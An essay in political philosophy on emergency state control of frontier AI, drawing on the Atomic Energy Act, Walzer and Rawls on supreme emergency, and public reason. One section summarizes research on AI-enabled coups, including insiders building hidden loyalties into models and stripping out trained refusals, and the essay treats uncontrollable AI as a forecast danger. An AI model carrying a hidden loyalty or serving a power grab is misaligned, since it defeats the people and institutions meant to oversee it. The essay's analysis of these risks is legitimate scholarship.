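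In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share much of this reasoning. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and want governments to track advanced chips, keep them from terrorists and help protect model weights. But they think a state that openly tries to dominate the world through AI will provoke its rivals to sabotage the effort.

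Proposals from the fall of 2026 rely more on the president. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must take responsibility for securing frontier labs instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. From the left, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensating their owners.

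A sudden takeover may be the least likely way for the state to gain control. The Cairo Review describes "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private but the government gains increasing authority over them. First, officials learn about the models through reporting and testing. Second, they set conditions on training, release and customers. Third, the companies come to depend on classified work and secure government facilities. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis strikes. The article lists four developments that could speed up this process: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a breakthrough by China.

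Leicht expects much the same and is uneasy about it. He thinks the security concerns are real and that the government will act on them whatever critics say. Each restriction will address a real worry about theft, jailbreaks or copying, and part of it will usually remain after the protests. Most of this gradual tightening happens without an emergency, so supporters of the six-step argument cannot defend it by saying that there was no time to ask Congress.

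### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

People who want state control of AI often cite the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) traces how far the comparison has spread. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

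The closest legal precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, and gave it ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Companies could work for the commission but not own the material. The act abolished patents on atomic weapons and made information about weapons and the production of fissionable material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working without government help. It remained the basic law until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors under license.

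The comparison holds in some respects. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and mistakes with either can kill people who had no say. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to uranium because a state can limit what others build by controlling either scarce input. The act also shows that a democracy can put a technology under state monopoly and later relax its control.

Frontier AI, though, belongs to companies with private investors and many customers. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb project, so Congress had no large private industry to take over. Gibbons adds that an AI model does most of its harm after release, when people around the world use it for their own purposes, whereas governments have never released nuclear weapons to the public.

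Secrecy also failed to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the act, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Britain, a wartime partner that the act also cut off, tested its own bomb in 1952. For AI the lead could be much shorter, because anyone can download an open-weight model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If Washington locked up every American model, it would gain months, which might be enough to repair hospital and bank software but not to keep the capability out of other hands.

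The act is a poor precedent for leaving emergencies to the executive, because Congress made the decision. Legislators debated for months whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy, chose civilians, and created a joint committee that the commission had to keep fully informed. The president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is the part of the nuclear system that does rest on executive discretion. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with it and that members of Congress have proposed limits.

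### How control of AI could help a small group seize power

Even an executive with good intelligence and honest motives might make the world more dangerous by taking control of frontier AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought explain why in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many helpers, including soldiers to follow orders, clerks to process them, and engineers to keep the electricity on. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers took Berlin with several thousand troops, but civil servants refused to cooperate, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

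Advanced AI could do much of what a would-be dictator's helpers do. Systems that break into networks, read intercepted messages, plan operations and steer drones would replace people who might refuse. A model refuses only what its training leads it to refuse, so whoever controls the training can remove those refusals. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, are among those a would-be dictator would want most.

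Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside a project could build a hidden loyalty into models that the rest of the government then adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Emergency control by the executive makes the third easier, since it gives a few officials the best model and classifies what the model can do.

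Emergency state control could also sustain itself. Leicht suggests that a government with the most advanced AI could use it to track chips, watch competing developers and stay ahead of them. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want governments closely involved, warn that AI surveillance could support a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

AI that lets a president do more with fewer people especially weakens Posner and Vermeule's argument. Politics restrained Bush in 2008 because he needed Congress and the public to go along with him, and a president who needs fewer people needs less of their trust. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that earlier expansions of presidential power still ran into human limitations, which AI removes. Resistance, Locke's last resort, would weaken as well, because it works best against a ruler who depends on the people resisting.

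Defenders reply that this danger is a forecast, as uncertain as the forecasts of catastrophe that critics ask them to prove. That is true, but it is no reason to consider only one of the two speculative dangers. Defenders also point out that the head of an AI company could misuse exclusive access in the same way and is unelected. Gibbons compares executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to a president with sole launch authority.

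The comparison with companies is a strong argument against leaving frontier AI entirely in private hands, but a much weaker one for executive discretion. Elections, courts and Congress make a president more accountable than a chief executive, yet under the six-step argument, the courts and Congress would have to wait until afterwards. Davidson and his coauthors recommend giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Leicht would also divide authority, keeping civilian agencies involved and giving outside evaluators a formal role, so that the government could act on a threat without putting everything under one office.

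### Researchers who leave and rivals who react

Coercion may also destroy what the government is trying to control. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, works through a hypothetical case. The government first compels a company to hand over an existing model, which competitors overtake within a few months. It then forces the company to train a version without the refusals the government dislikes. Staff comply, but slowly. Three or four senior researchers leave, managers spend their time reorganizing, and investors start to price in political risk. The government eventually has to guarantee the company's debts and ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

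The scenario is a thought experiment, and each step could go differently, but some evidence supports parts of it. Many leading researchers are rich enough to quit, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Meta paid some researchers tens of millions of dollars and still failed to catch up with the leaders. The Cairo Review finds a similar worry in China, where the state has far more power over companies but has reason to fear that a heavy-handed takeover would drive talented people away.

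How much the loss of researchers matters depends on why the government intervened. Losing the best ones would defeat an effort to stay ahead of China, but officials trying to stop a dangerous model may accept a slower lab. Defenders can add that scientists joined the Manhattan Project willingly, and that researchers frightened by their own work may welcome government control, which Leicht thinks is already happening. They can also say that labs will depend less on individual researchers as AI does more of the research. But a project that needs fewer people also has fewer people who could refuse to take part in an abuse.

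Rival states would react too. Hendrycks and colleagues call the present situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", meaning that each great power can cripple the others' AI projects, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and has a reason to do so if a rival seems close to a decisive lead. A government crash program would look more like a bid for that lead than a company's product launch does. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing could come to see American labs as part of a national security project, and both governments would then tie their labs more closely to the state.

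Defenders answer that China already has reason to see the labs this way, given reports that the National Security Agency has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. They can also argue that only governments can make and enforce treaties, so any agreement to slow down requires some public authority over the companies. This is probably their best reply on the international side, but it supports a government that can bind its companies, and a statute would bind them more credibly than an order the next president could reverse.

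This leaves the executive a narrower power than Aschenbrenner's or Schmitt's. An official who learns on a Friday that attackers are using a model against hospitals should be able to stop access that night, and Locke's reasons for allowing this are hard to rebut. Those reasons no longer apply once the legislature has had time to act. In late November 2026, more than five months after the directive against Anthropic, Congress was still considering its AI emergency bills. A legislature that has not agreed after five months has had time to act, so an executive who then acts alone is overriding a political disagreement, although defenders of executive power may see the delay as proof that legislatures are of little use.

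## Supreme emergency in Walzer and Rawls

In Locke's example, a fire justifies pulling down an innocent man's house. It is much harder to say whether any danger could justify killing the man. Giving the decision to a legislature or a court instead of a president does not settle the question, because most people think that deliberately killing the innocent is wrong whoever orders it. The doctrine of supreme emergency is the best-known attempt to say when a government may do so anyway. Walzer and Rawls both worked it out from the British bombing of German cities. People who fear an AI catastrophe can use the same reasoning to argue that the usual limits no longer apply when humanity's survival is at stake.

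### Walzer's two conditions

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill, who used it in 1939 when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's iron ore. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) thought that Churchill was exaggerating to get around the rules of war, but that the phrase contained a real argument. Those rules forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, even attacks that would help win a battle. Walzer would override them only when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

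Walzer insists on both conditions because leaders tend to rely on the first alone. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British cabinet member and former prime minister, argued that a man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that every losing side has its back to the wall, and that defeat can mean anything from a lost province to the murder of millions. He counts only threats at the far end of that range, where he places Nazism, and advises a "wary disbelief" toward most other wartime claims of supreme emergency.

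Walzer had more trouble with a threat to a single nation. We do not usually think that a person may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, so why may a state kill innocent foreigners to save itself? Walzer thought numbers could not be the whole answer, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. He argued that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. He therefore concluded, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a single nation facing such a threat may kill innocent people to save itself. In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", he described the value at stake as a community's "ongoingness", the passing of its way of life from one generation to the next.

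### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940 Britain's Bomber Command had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, its orders were simply to aim at the center of a city, and by early 1942 crews were to aim at residential areas rather than dockyards or factories. The bombers could survive only at night, when they could hardly find anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that about a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Britain had no other means of striking at Germany, whose armies were winning everywhere.

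Walzer describes Britain's choice to bomb German cities as a wager of a "determinate crime" (killing innocent people) against an "immeasurable evil" (a Nazi victory). A leader may make that wager only after studying the case closely, taking the best advice and looking for alternatives, and only if his fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. On those terms Walzer accepts the bombing from late 1940 until the summer of 1942.

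The justification lapsed because other ways of winning appeared. Churchill said in July 1942 that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had "rendered other possibilities open", yet the raids grew heavier. By Walzer's count they killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them after the emergency had passed. He put the deaths at Dresden, in February 1945, at about 100,000, though historians have since reduced the figure to about 25,000. Defenders of the later raids argued that the bombing would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that neither a faster victory nor a saving of lives is ever enough, since the exemption exists only to avert disaster for a whole community.

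Walzer rejects the atomic bombing of Hiroshima for a further reason. American officials compared the bomb with the casualties of an invasion and continued firebombing, but the United States itself planned both in pursuit of unconditional surrender. Britain in 1940 could say that Hitler would win if it did not bomb, whereas Truman's advisers were saying that if they did not drop the bomb, they would do something worse. Walzer thinks the United States first owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation.

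### Dirty hands

On Walzer's view, even a leader who wagers correctly is guilty. He calls commanders who kill civilians in a supreme emergency "murderers, though in a good cause". Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands, after Walzer's 1973 article. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) begins its survey of the debate with his line about the moral politician: "it is by his dirty hands that we know him."

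Walzer holds that an act can be both necessary and wrong. This sounds like a contradiction, but he accepts it because the alternatives seem worse to him. If necessity erased the wrong, the victims would have no grounds for complaint, and leaders would find the next such decision easier. He does not want to put these leaders on trial, but he does want some public way of assigning blame.

Walzer's example is Arthur Harris, who ran Bomber Command from 1942. After the war the government gave Harris no peerage, unlike other famous commanders, and Westminster Abbey put up a plaque to the fighter pilots but none to the bomber crews. Walzer found this cruel to men who had followed orders, and thought Churchill deserved a full share of the blame. He wrote that Churchill should have told the country about the moral wrongs done to secure its survival. Churchill never did, and most Britons surveyed in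 1944 still believed the raids were aimed only at military targets.

Walzer's 1973 article also covered much smaller wrongs, such as a candidate's corrupt deal with a local political boss to win an election. In "Emergency Ethics" he allows dirty hands only when the community's very existence is in danger, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* calls a "dramatic shift". Under the earlier view, an official who lies about a dangerous AI model to prevent a panic might commit a necessary wrong for which he should answer. Under the later view, the lie is an ordinary wrong unless the country's survival depends on it.

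### Rawls's version

In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) asked whether Britain could ever properly have bombed Hamburg and Berlin, and answered "Yes", when it stood alone against Germany's superior power. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) changed his answer to "Possibly" and added that Britain had to be sure the bombing would do some substantial good. A doubtful or marginal gain would not be enough.

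Rawls's dates are looser than Walzer's. He thought the exemption held at least from the fall of France in June 1940 until the Soviet Union beat off the first German assault in the fall of 1941. He also thought one could argue for extending it through 1942, or even to the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. The bombing of Dresden was "clearly too late". In his view the United States never had the exemption in its war with Japan, so he judged the firebombing of Japanese cities and the atomic attacks very grave wrongs.

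Rawls gives two reasons why Germany could not be allowed to win: Nazism threatened incalculable evil for civilized life everywhere, and the future of constitutional democracy was at stake. Neither reason is the survival of Britain as such. Rawls said he did not depart from Walzer in any significant respect, but Medina (2024), in *The Incompatibility of Rawls’s Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, notes that Walzer ignores the moral quality of the threatened community, whereas Rawls reserves the exemption for the defense of what he calls well-ordered peoples, meaning liberal democracies and other non-aggressive societies that respect human rights and consult their members. A tyranny facing destruction could appeal to Walzer's exemption but hardly to Rawls's. Rawls even thought that a democracy might do better to accept defeat if the enemy offered reasonable terms, which Hitler never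 would have.

In a footnote to *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls states that the ban on torturing prisoners of war still holds in a supreme emergency. He does not explain why torture should be worse than bombing a city, but the footnote shows that a supreme emergency lifts only the rule protecting civilians and does not suspend morality in general.

Rawls also thought that citizens and leaders must settle these principles long before a crisis. By 1945 the bombing of civilians had become accepted practice, and he doubted that stating the principles then could have changed the outcome. Leaders under pressure reason only about means and ends, and such reasoning, he wrote, "justifies too much, too quickly".

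### Objections

The Australian philosopher Tony Coady objects that the exemption favors states. Lowy's *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer* explains that Walzer's doctrine concerns danger to an established polity such as a state. Coady defines terrorism as organized violence against noncombatants for political purposes. Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* notes that a state can commit it as easily as a guerrilla movement can. If Britain could plead supreme emergency, it is hard to see why a stateless people under attack could not. Coady would refuse the plea to everyone, because he thinks any exemption will increase the killing.

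Walzer can answer part of this objection. He later allowed that terrorism might be defensible for a people facing genocide, and the value he appeals to, the survival of a community, does not depend on having a state. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends the doctrine against the charge of inconsistency and argues that its conditions keep it "tightly cabined". But each concession to fairness lets more people claim the exemption, and with AI the number could become very large. If the danger is human extinction, everyone is a member of the threatened community. A private citizen who is sure that a laboratory is about to end the world could use the same premises as a government to justify attacking its staff. Coady's worry is a good reason to set the bar high for governments too.

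Any party to a conflict can also claim to meet the conditions. Walzer knew this, and wrote that the words "emergency" and "crisis" prepare people for brutality. His safeguard is the judgment of a detached observer. Rawls likewise held that the exemption depends on objective circumstances, but conceded that people will sometimes judge these differently. Neither describes an institution that would make the judgment, so in practice the leaders who want to act decide whether the exemption applies.

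In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz finds Walzer's view too vague, since "ongoingness" could cover the loss of a language or a constitution as well as mass murder. His own "moral disaster" view has the same structure but is much less permissive, because it requires the threat of genocide or of a people's expulsion from its land. On that account, deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. The stricter definition also avoids having to explain why a political community should be worth more than the lives of the people in it, which Walzer admitted he could not fully do.

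The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend denies that a supreme emergency creates what the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman calls a "special permission", a moral permission to do what morality ordinarily forbids. Orend calls such an emergency a moral tragedy, in which every option "involves a severe moral violation" (quoted in Bellamy, *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*). He still expects leaders to act, but only as a last resort and after a public declaration, and he denies that they have a right to. Nicholas Parkin also defends the tragic reading, against the argument that preventing a great evil makes the mass killing of innocent people permissible.

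Walzer's guilty leader and Orend's tragic one would probably do the same things and feel equally bad about them. But Walzer's leader can tell the victims' families that he chose correctly and wronged them, whereas Orend's can say only that he wronged them and that every option was wrong. Orend's version has a practical advantage in public debate, since officials cannot cite a tragedy as a precedent in the way they can cite a permission.

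Medina argues that the supreme emergency exemption contradicts Rawls's own theory of justice, which follows Immanuel Kant in requiring us to treat people as ends and never merely as means. Bombing civilians to break a government's will treats them merely as means, so Medina calls what Rawls permits "emergency terrorism". A defender can reply that Rawls never expected the priorities of his theory to hold in every extreme case, but this concedes that the theory stops providing guidance when a frightened government most needs it.

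The exemption is also hard to reconcile with some religious beliefs. Catholic teaching on double effect allows a soldier to cause civilian deaths that he foresees, but never to intend them, even in a supreme emergency. Rawls concluded that this teaching is incompatible with a statesman's duties in a liberal democracy. *Irreconcilable Disagreement* (Eberle 2021) examines this claim. If Rawls is right, a leader who believes, as many conscientious citizens do, that one must never deliberately kill the innocent could not both follow his conscience and do his duty in a supreme emergency. It seems odd for Rawls to ask citizens to accept this, since he wanted to justify state power to all reasonable citizens.

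### Is a forecast catastrophe imminent?

Walzer and Rawls were writing about human enemies, not machines. Philosophers have since applied the idea to dangers without an enemy, such as epidemics. The extension is natural, because disease can destroy a community just as invasion can. One explanation of the exemption from moral rules, in both war and public health, is that we usually cannot clearly foresee the consequences of breaking a rule, so firm rules protect us from our own bad guesses. On this view, in a supreme emergency we are no longer uncertain, because we can see that keeping the rule will bring disaster.

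That explanation counts against using the exemption for AI at present. In 1940 the British government could see that the German army had reached the Channel, whereas a government that fears a self-improving AI system has test results, incidents and arguments about what may come next, which experts interpret differently.

People who expect a catastrophe can answer that imminence is a stand-in for whether this is the last chance to act. The emergency ended in the summer of 1942 because Britain had gained other options, even though Hitler was still in power and still at war. If a system that escapes human control can never be brought back, the last chance to act comes before the disaster is visible, perhaps long before.

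This is a strong reply, but the same reasoning justifies preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it may be too weak to resist later. Walzer rejects preventive war. In his 2006 preface, on the invasion of Iraq, he wrote that governments should respond to evil that others are doing, not evil that they are capable of doing. He did allow "preventive force" short of war, such as arms embargoes and inspections, based on a reasonable perception of danger. Applied to AI, this suggests that more severe measures need stronger evidence, so that a credible forecast can support inspections and chip restrictions, but killing people requires a danger that a detached observer can see.

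A government making the last-chance argument also has to show that milder measures have failed or cannot work. This will be hard if it has not yet tried a statute, mandatory inspections or a treaty. The Hiroshima case adds another test. A government that is itself racing to build superintelligence cannot count the dangers of its own project as an emergency that excuses extreme measures unless a rival would create the same danger anyway, and it would need separate evidence for that.

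### Is it the right kind of danger?

Human extinction counts as a supreme emergency on every account, including Primoratz's. In "Emergency Ethics", Walzer calls the destruction of humanity the only loss greater than the end of one's own community.

The permanent loss of self-government is a more doubtful case of supreme emergency. Walzer counts the freedom of political communities, along with their survival, among the highest values of international society, and the threat to constitutional democracy is one of Rawls's two reasons for thinking Britain faced such an emergency. But conquest by an ordinary aggressor also ends self-government for a time, and Walzer did not think Japan's "more ordinary" expansion posed a supreme emergency. The argument therefore depends on the loss being permanent. Poland lost its independence in 1795 and recovered it in 1918 because Poles had kept a language and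 a national memory and the empires that ruled them collapsed. If AI systems, or a few people controlling them, could prevent any such recovery, the loss would be closer to the death of the community. Even this would probably not be enough for Primoratz unless people faced extermination or expulsion.

Most of the dangers that governments cite fall far short of a supreme emergency. An attack on hospital computers could kill many people, and a government should work hard to stop it, but the country would survive. Falling behind China is not in itself a supreme emergency either. The best counterargument is in Walzer's chapter on nuclear weapons, where he wrote that advances in technology should not put any nation "at the mercy of a great power". Even there he defended only the threat of retaliation, and he called that threat immoral.

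### Does a suspension order cross an absolute limit?

The supreme emergency exemption exists to override one of the strictest prohibitions, and an order to stop selling a product violates no such prohibition. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models in June 2026, the company lost revenue and its customers lost a tool for about two and a half weeks. The government owed reasons for those losses, but a company has no absolute right to keep a product on the market. Aviation authorities around the world did not need a theory of supreme emergency to justify grounding Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

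A suspension order needs an ordinary justification. The danger should be real and supported by evidence, the order should be likely to reduce it, no milder measure should work as well, and the burdens should be proportionate. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, argues that even supreme emergencies call for no rules beyond the familiar ones for when a government may override rights. Whether or not he is right about bombing cities, those rules are enough for a suspension order, which is more like a product recall.

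Confusing the two standards can make a suspension too hard or too easy to justify. A company might argue that only imminent extinction justifies one, which would make AI harder to regulate than aircraft. An official might argue that because AI could end the world, he need not show that this particular model is dangerous. The official's mistake is more tempting because every objection looks petty next to the imagined catastrophe.

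The same holds, with some qualifications, for the other controls. Reporting duties and early government access restrict a company much less than a suspension does. Compelled service and government takeover are more serious, particularly if officials force researchers to do work they think is wrong. But democracies have drafted soldiers and seized railroads without claiming the right to kill innocent people.

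### Measures that might need the exemption

Mass surveillance comes closer to breaching the rule that Walzer and Rawls had in mind. As computing gets cheaper, a government that wanted to stop anyone from building a dangerous model might have to watch a great many people. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers monitor the feeds. Surveillance does not breach the rule, because it kills nobody, but it takes away privacy, and with it much of the freedom to organize and dissent, from millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

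Universal surveillance is hard to defend as an emergency measure mainly because of its duration. Britain's emergency lasted about two years, while the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI system would remain forever. Walzer faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which he said had made supreme emergency "a permanent condition". He tolerated deterrence partly because the civilians it holds hostage still "lead normal lives". He thought no one would have accepted it for long if it had required keeping millions of people under restraint, as universal surveillance would. Permanent surveillance might also cause the loss of self-government that it was meant to prevent.

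Force against foreign data centers is the case closest to the original supreme emergency. The kinds of sabotage that Hendrycks and his coauthors expect between great powers differ morally. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run and harms no one needs a justification for interfering with another country, but no exemption from the ban on killing civilians. Cutting a city's power to stop one data center would hurt hospitals and homes, and would be much harder to defend.

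A missile strike on the building would kill technicians and guards. Walzer thought an army may attack munitions workers in their factories, though not in their homes, so people who maintain a military AI system might be legitimate targets in a war. Staff at a commercial data center that also serves banks and online shops look more like ordinary civilians. An attacker might say that he aimed at the machines and merely foresaw the deaths. But Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders who knowingly cause innocent deaths already face a supreme emergency, even if they do not intend those deaths. On his view, a leader who ordered the strike at night, when few staff were present, would still have dirty hands.

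Agreeing on how many deaths would be proportionate is harder between countries than within one. Rawls proposed that peoples argue with one another from principles that all decent societies could accept, including societies that do not regard their members as equals. Williams, in *War and Global Public Reason*, objects that this makes it impossible to calculate proportionality in war, because one cannot weigh lives without taking a position on whether they have equal worth. If Williams is right, a government about to bomb a foreign data center could not justify the number of deaths to the other side in the shared terms that Rawls wanted.

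Rawls's requirement of a substantial good means that the attacker would also have to show that the strike would work. Destroying one data center might delay a project by months while the researchers, their knowledge and copies of the model survived elsewhere, and it might start a war between nuclear powers. Before striking, the attacker would owe the other side a serious attempt at negotiation, as Walzer and Rawls argued in the case of Hiroshima.

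## What public reason requires of emergency power

An order to suspend an AI model breaks no absolute prohibition, so a government does not need a supreme emergency to justify one. It does need reasons, and Rawls thought that only certain kinds of reason were acceptable. He set out this requirement in *Political Liberalism* (1993) as the liberal principle of legitimacy. In the original wording, which Perju quotes in *The Second Coming of Political Liberalism*, a government uses its power properly only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse.

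In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) restated the principle in terms of reciprocity. Officials must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. He applied this to particular laws as well as to the constitution. Under the 1993 wording, a minister could defend a suspension by pointing to a constitution that everyone can accept, but under the later wording the law that the minister relies on needs its own defense.

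People subject to emergency power must be able to accept the reason for it as free and equal citizens, not just understand it. Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553, and Rawls remarks that Servetus could understand perfectly well why John Calvin wanted him burned. But Servetus could not have accepted the reason on those terms. An AI company might likewise understand that a minister is punishing it for criticizing him, but be unable to accept that reason.

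### Which decisions, and which reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Rawls applied public reason only to constitutional essentials, which are the structure of government and citizens' basic rights, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. On other questions, he thought citizens and legislators may vote according to their religious or philosophical views. But philosophers such as Charles Larmore and Jonathan Quong apply the requirement to almost any use of state coercion.

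A law that lets the executive act with fewer checks changes the structure of government, so public reason applies to it even on Rawls's narrow view of its scope. An order to suspend a single model looks more like ordinary policy, which Rawls could exempt because a legislature votes on it. An emergency order skips that vote, which is a good reason to apply public reason to it as well.

The duty to use public reason falls on judges, officials and candidates for office. Company executives, researchers, priests and journalists may argue from any outlook they like. Ordinary citizens should think as if they were legislators, and should vote against officials who ignore public reason. Rawls calls this the duty of civility. He says it is only a moral duty, because a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech.

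Public reasons appeal to political values. Rawls takes several from the preamble to the US Constitution, including the common defense, the general welfare and the blessings of liberty. He excludes ideals about how to live, even secular ones. For example, he allows appeals to political autonomy, meaning a person's legal independence and equal share in political power, but not to the moral ideal of an independent, self-examining life, because many religious citizens reject it. So an official may argue that an AI system would take decisions away from voters, but not that people who rely on chatbots live shallow lives.

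Public reason also needs shared rules of evidence. Rawls wanted officials to rely on widely accepted plain truths and on the findings of science when these are not controversial. He would have them leave out elaborate theories of economic equilibrium, for example, if economists dispute them. Much of what experts say about future AI is disputed, so this rule is harder to satisfy for AI than for an unsafe aircraft.

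Officials may still mention their religious or philosophical beliefs, provided that "in due course" they give political reasons that are sufficient on their own. Rawls left it to practice whether this means the same day or some later day, a question that matters a great deal in an emergency.

### Shared reasons, or each citizen's own

Supporters of public reason disagree about whether citizens must share the reasons that justify a law. The consensus view, defended by Quong and close to Rawls's own, requires reasons that every reasonable citizen could recognize as relevant, even if they weigh them differently. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier developed the convergence view. Vallier explains in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010) that this view allows reasons from a person's whole outlook, including religion.

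The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Public Justification* states the common principle that a coercive law L is justified to a public if and only if each member i has a sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse L. A reason is sufficient if it has some support and no other consideration defeats it. Strict consensus theorists require Rᵢ to be the same for everyone, while convergence theorists allow it to differ from person to person, just as two people can both gain by trading apples for bananas without wanting the same fruit.

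Convergence lets people support a law for different reasons, so a Catholic, a utilitarian and a nationalist could all support a suspension power. But it also admits more objections, so it may be less permissive than it looks. An extra supporting reason helps only with the people who hold it, while a single undefeated objection can block the law for everyone. Convergence theorists usually add a presumption in favor of liberty, so the government may not coerce people if the justification fails.

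Suppose a legislature is considering four options: no emergency power over AI, a power to suspend a model for 14 days with a judge's approval, a power to suspend it for 45 days with review afterwards, and a power with no time limit. Three citizens rank them from best to worst:

- Ana fears an AI catastrophe. She prefers no time limit, then 45 days, then 14 days, then no power.
- Ben distrusts officials. He prefers 14 days, then no power, then 45 days, then no time limit.
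- Chloe hopes AI will cure diseases but accepts short delays. She prefers 14 days, then 45 days, then no power, then no time limit.

The 14-day power is the only one that all three prefer to having no power, so it is the only one that convergence can justify. If we add Dev, whose faith teaches that the state must never interfere with peaceful trade, convergence can't justify any of the powers, because he prefers having none.

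Critics call this the empty set objection. A consensus theorist avoids it by not counting Dev's reason, since other citizens could not be expected to share it. The theorist could also accept the 45-day power if the legislature adopted it on a reasonable balance of safety and liberty, even though Ben would have voted against it.

Gaus replied that people gain so much from having shared rules that they will usually prefer an imperfect rule to none. This is convincing for rules about contracts or theft but less so for a new emergency power, because people already live without it and some reasonably prefer to keep doing so. Gaus also wanted the public to judge laws one by one unless they strongly affect one another. A government therefore could not defend a suspension power by saying that citizens accept the constitution as a whole.

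*Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) takes a middle position, allowing citizens to rely on reasons that others do not share as long as everyone can assess those reasons by common standards. Someone who objected to a model's suspension because he had a private vision that the model was harmless would not meet this requirement.

The convergence view gives more weight to dissenters like Dev, which is an advantage when officials are frightened and in a hurry. Its weakness in this case is the presumption that doing nothing is neutral, even though a company's control of its model already depends on state power.

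### The constitutional crisis test

Rawls set a much higher bar for limiting political speech. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) counts these liberties as basic: freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. A government may limit one of these only to protect another, never for the general good. It may still regulate them, for instance by deciding who speaks when at a meeting, as long as it leaves the central part of each liberty intact.

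Rawls reached his test by criticizing the "clear and present danger" rule, which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes formulated for the Supreme Court in *Schenck v. United States* (1919). Holmes asked how dangerous the words were. In the same year he upheld a ten-year sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a socialist, because Debs's speech against the war might discourage recruits. Rawls thought that how dangerous the words were was the wrong question, since political speech is often dangerous and has to be free anyway.

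Justice Louis Brandeis improved the rule in 1927. He argued that if there is time to answer bad arguments, the remedy is more speech, and that "only an emergency can justify repression". Rawls admired this but thought Brandeis described the danger far too broadly by including serious economic or moral injury to the state. A government could call almost any crisis an emergency of that kind.

Rawls distinguished an emergency from a constitutional crisis. An emergency is a present or foreseeable threat of serious injury, even one as serious as the destruction of the state. In a constitutional crisis, democratic institutions cannot work effectively and their procedures for handling emergencies cannot operate. Only a constitutional crisis can justify restricting political speech, and then only temporarily and to save those institutions and the other basic liberties. Officials cannot meet this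 test merely by announcing a grave danger, even if they are taking effective steps against it.

War alone does not meet the test. The United States held elections in 1862 and 1864, during the Civil War, and Rawls concludes that if there was no constitutional crisis then, there has never been one in American history. When General Ambrose Burnside shut down the *Chicago Times* in June 1863 for its attacks on the war, President Lincoln revoked the order within days, and the Union survived even though the paper kept publishing.

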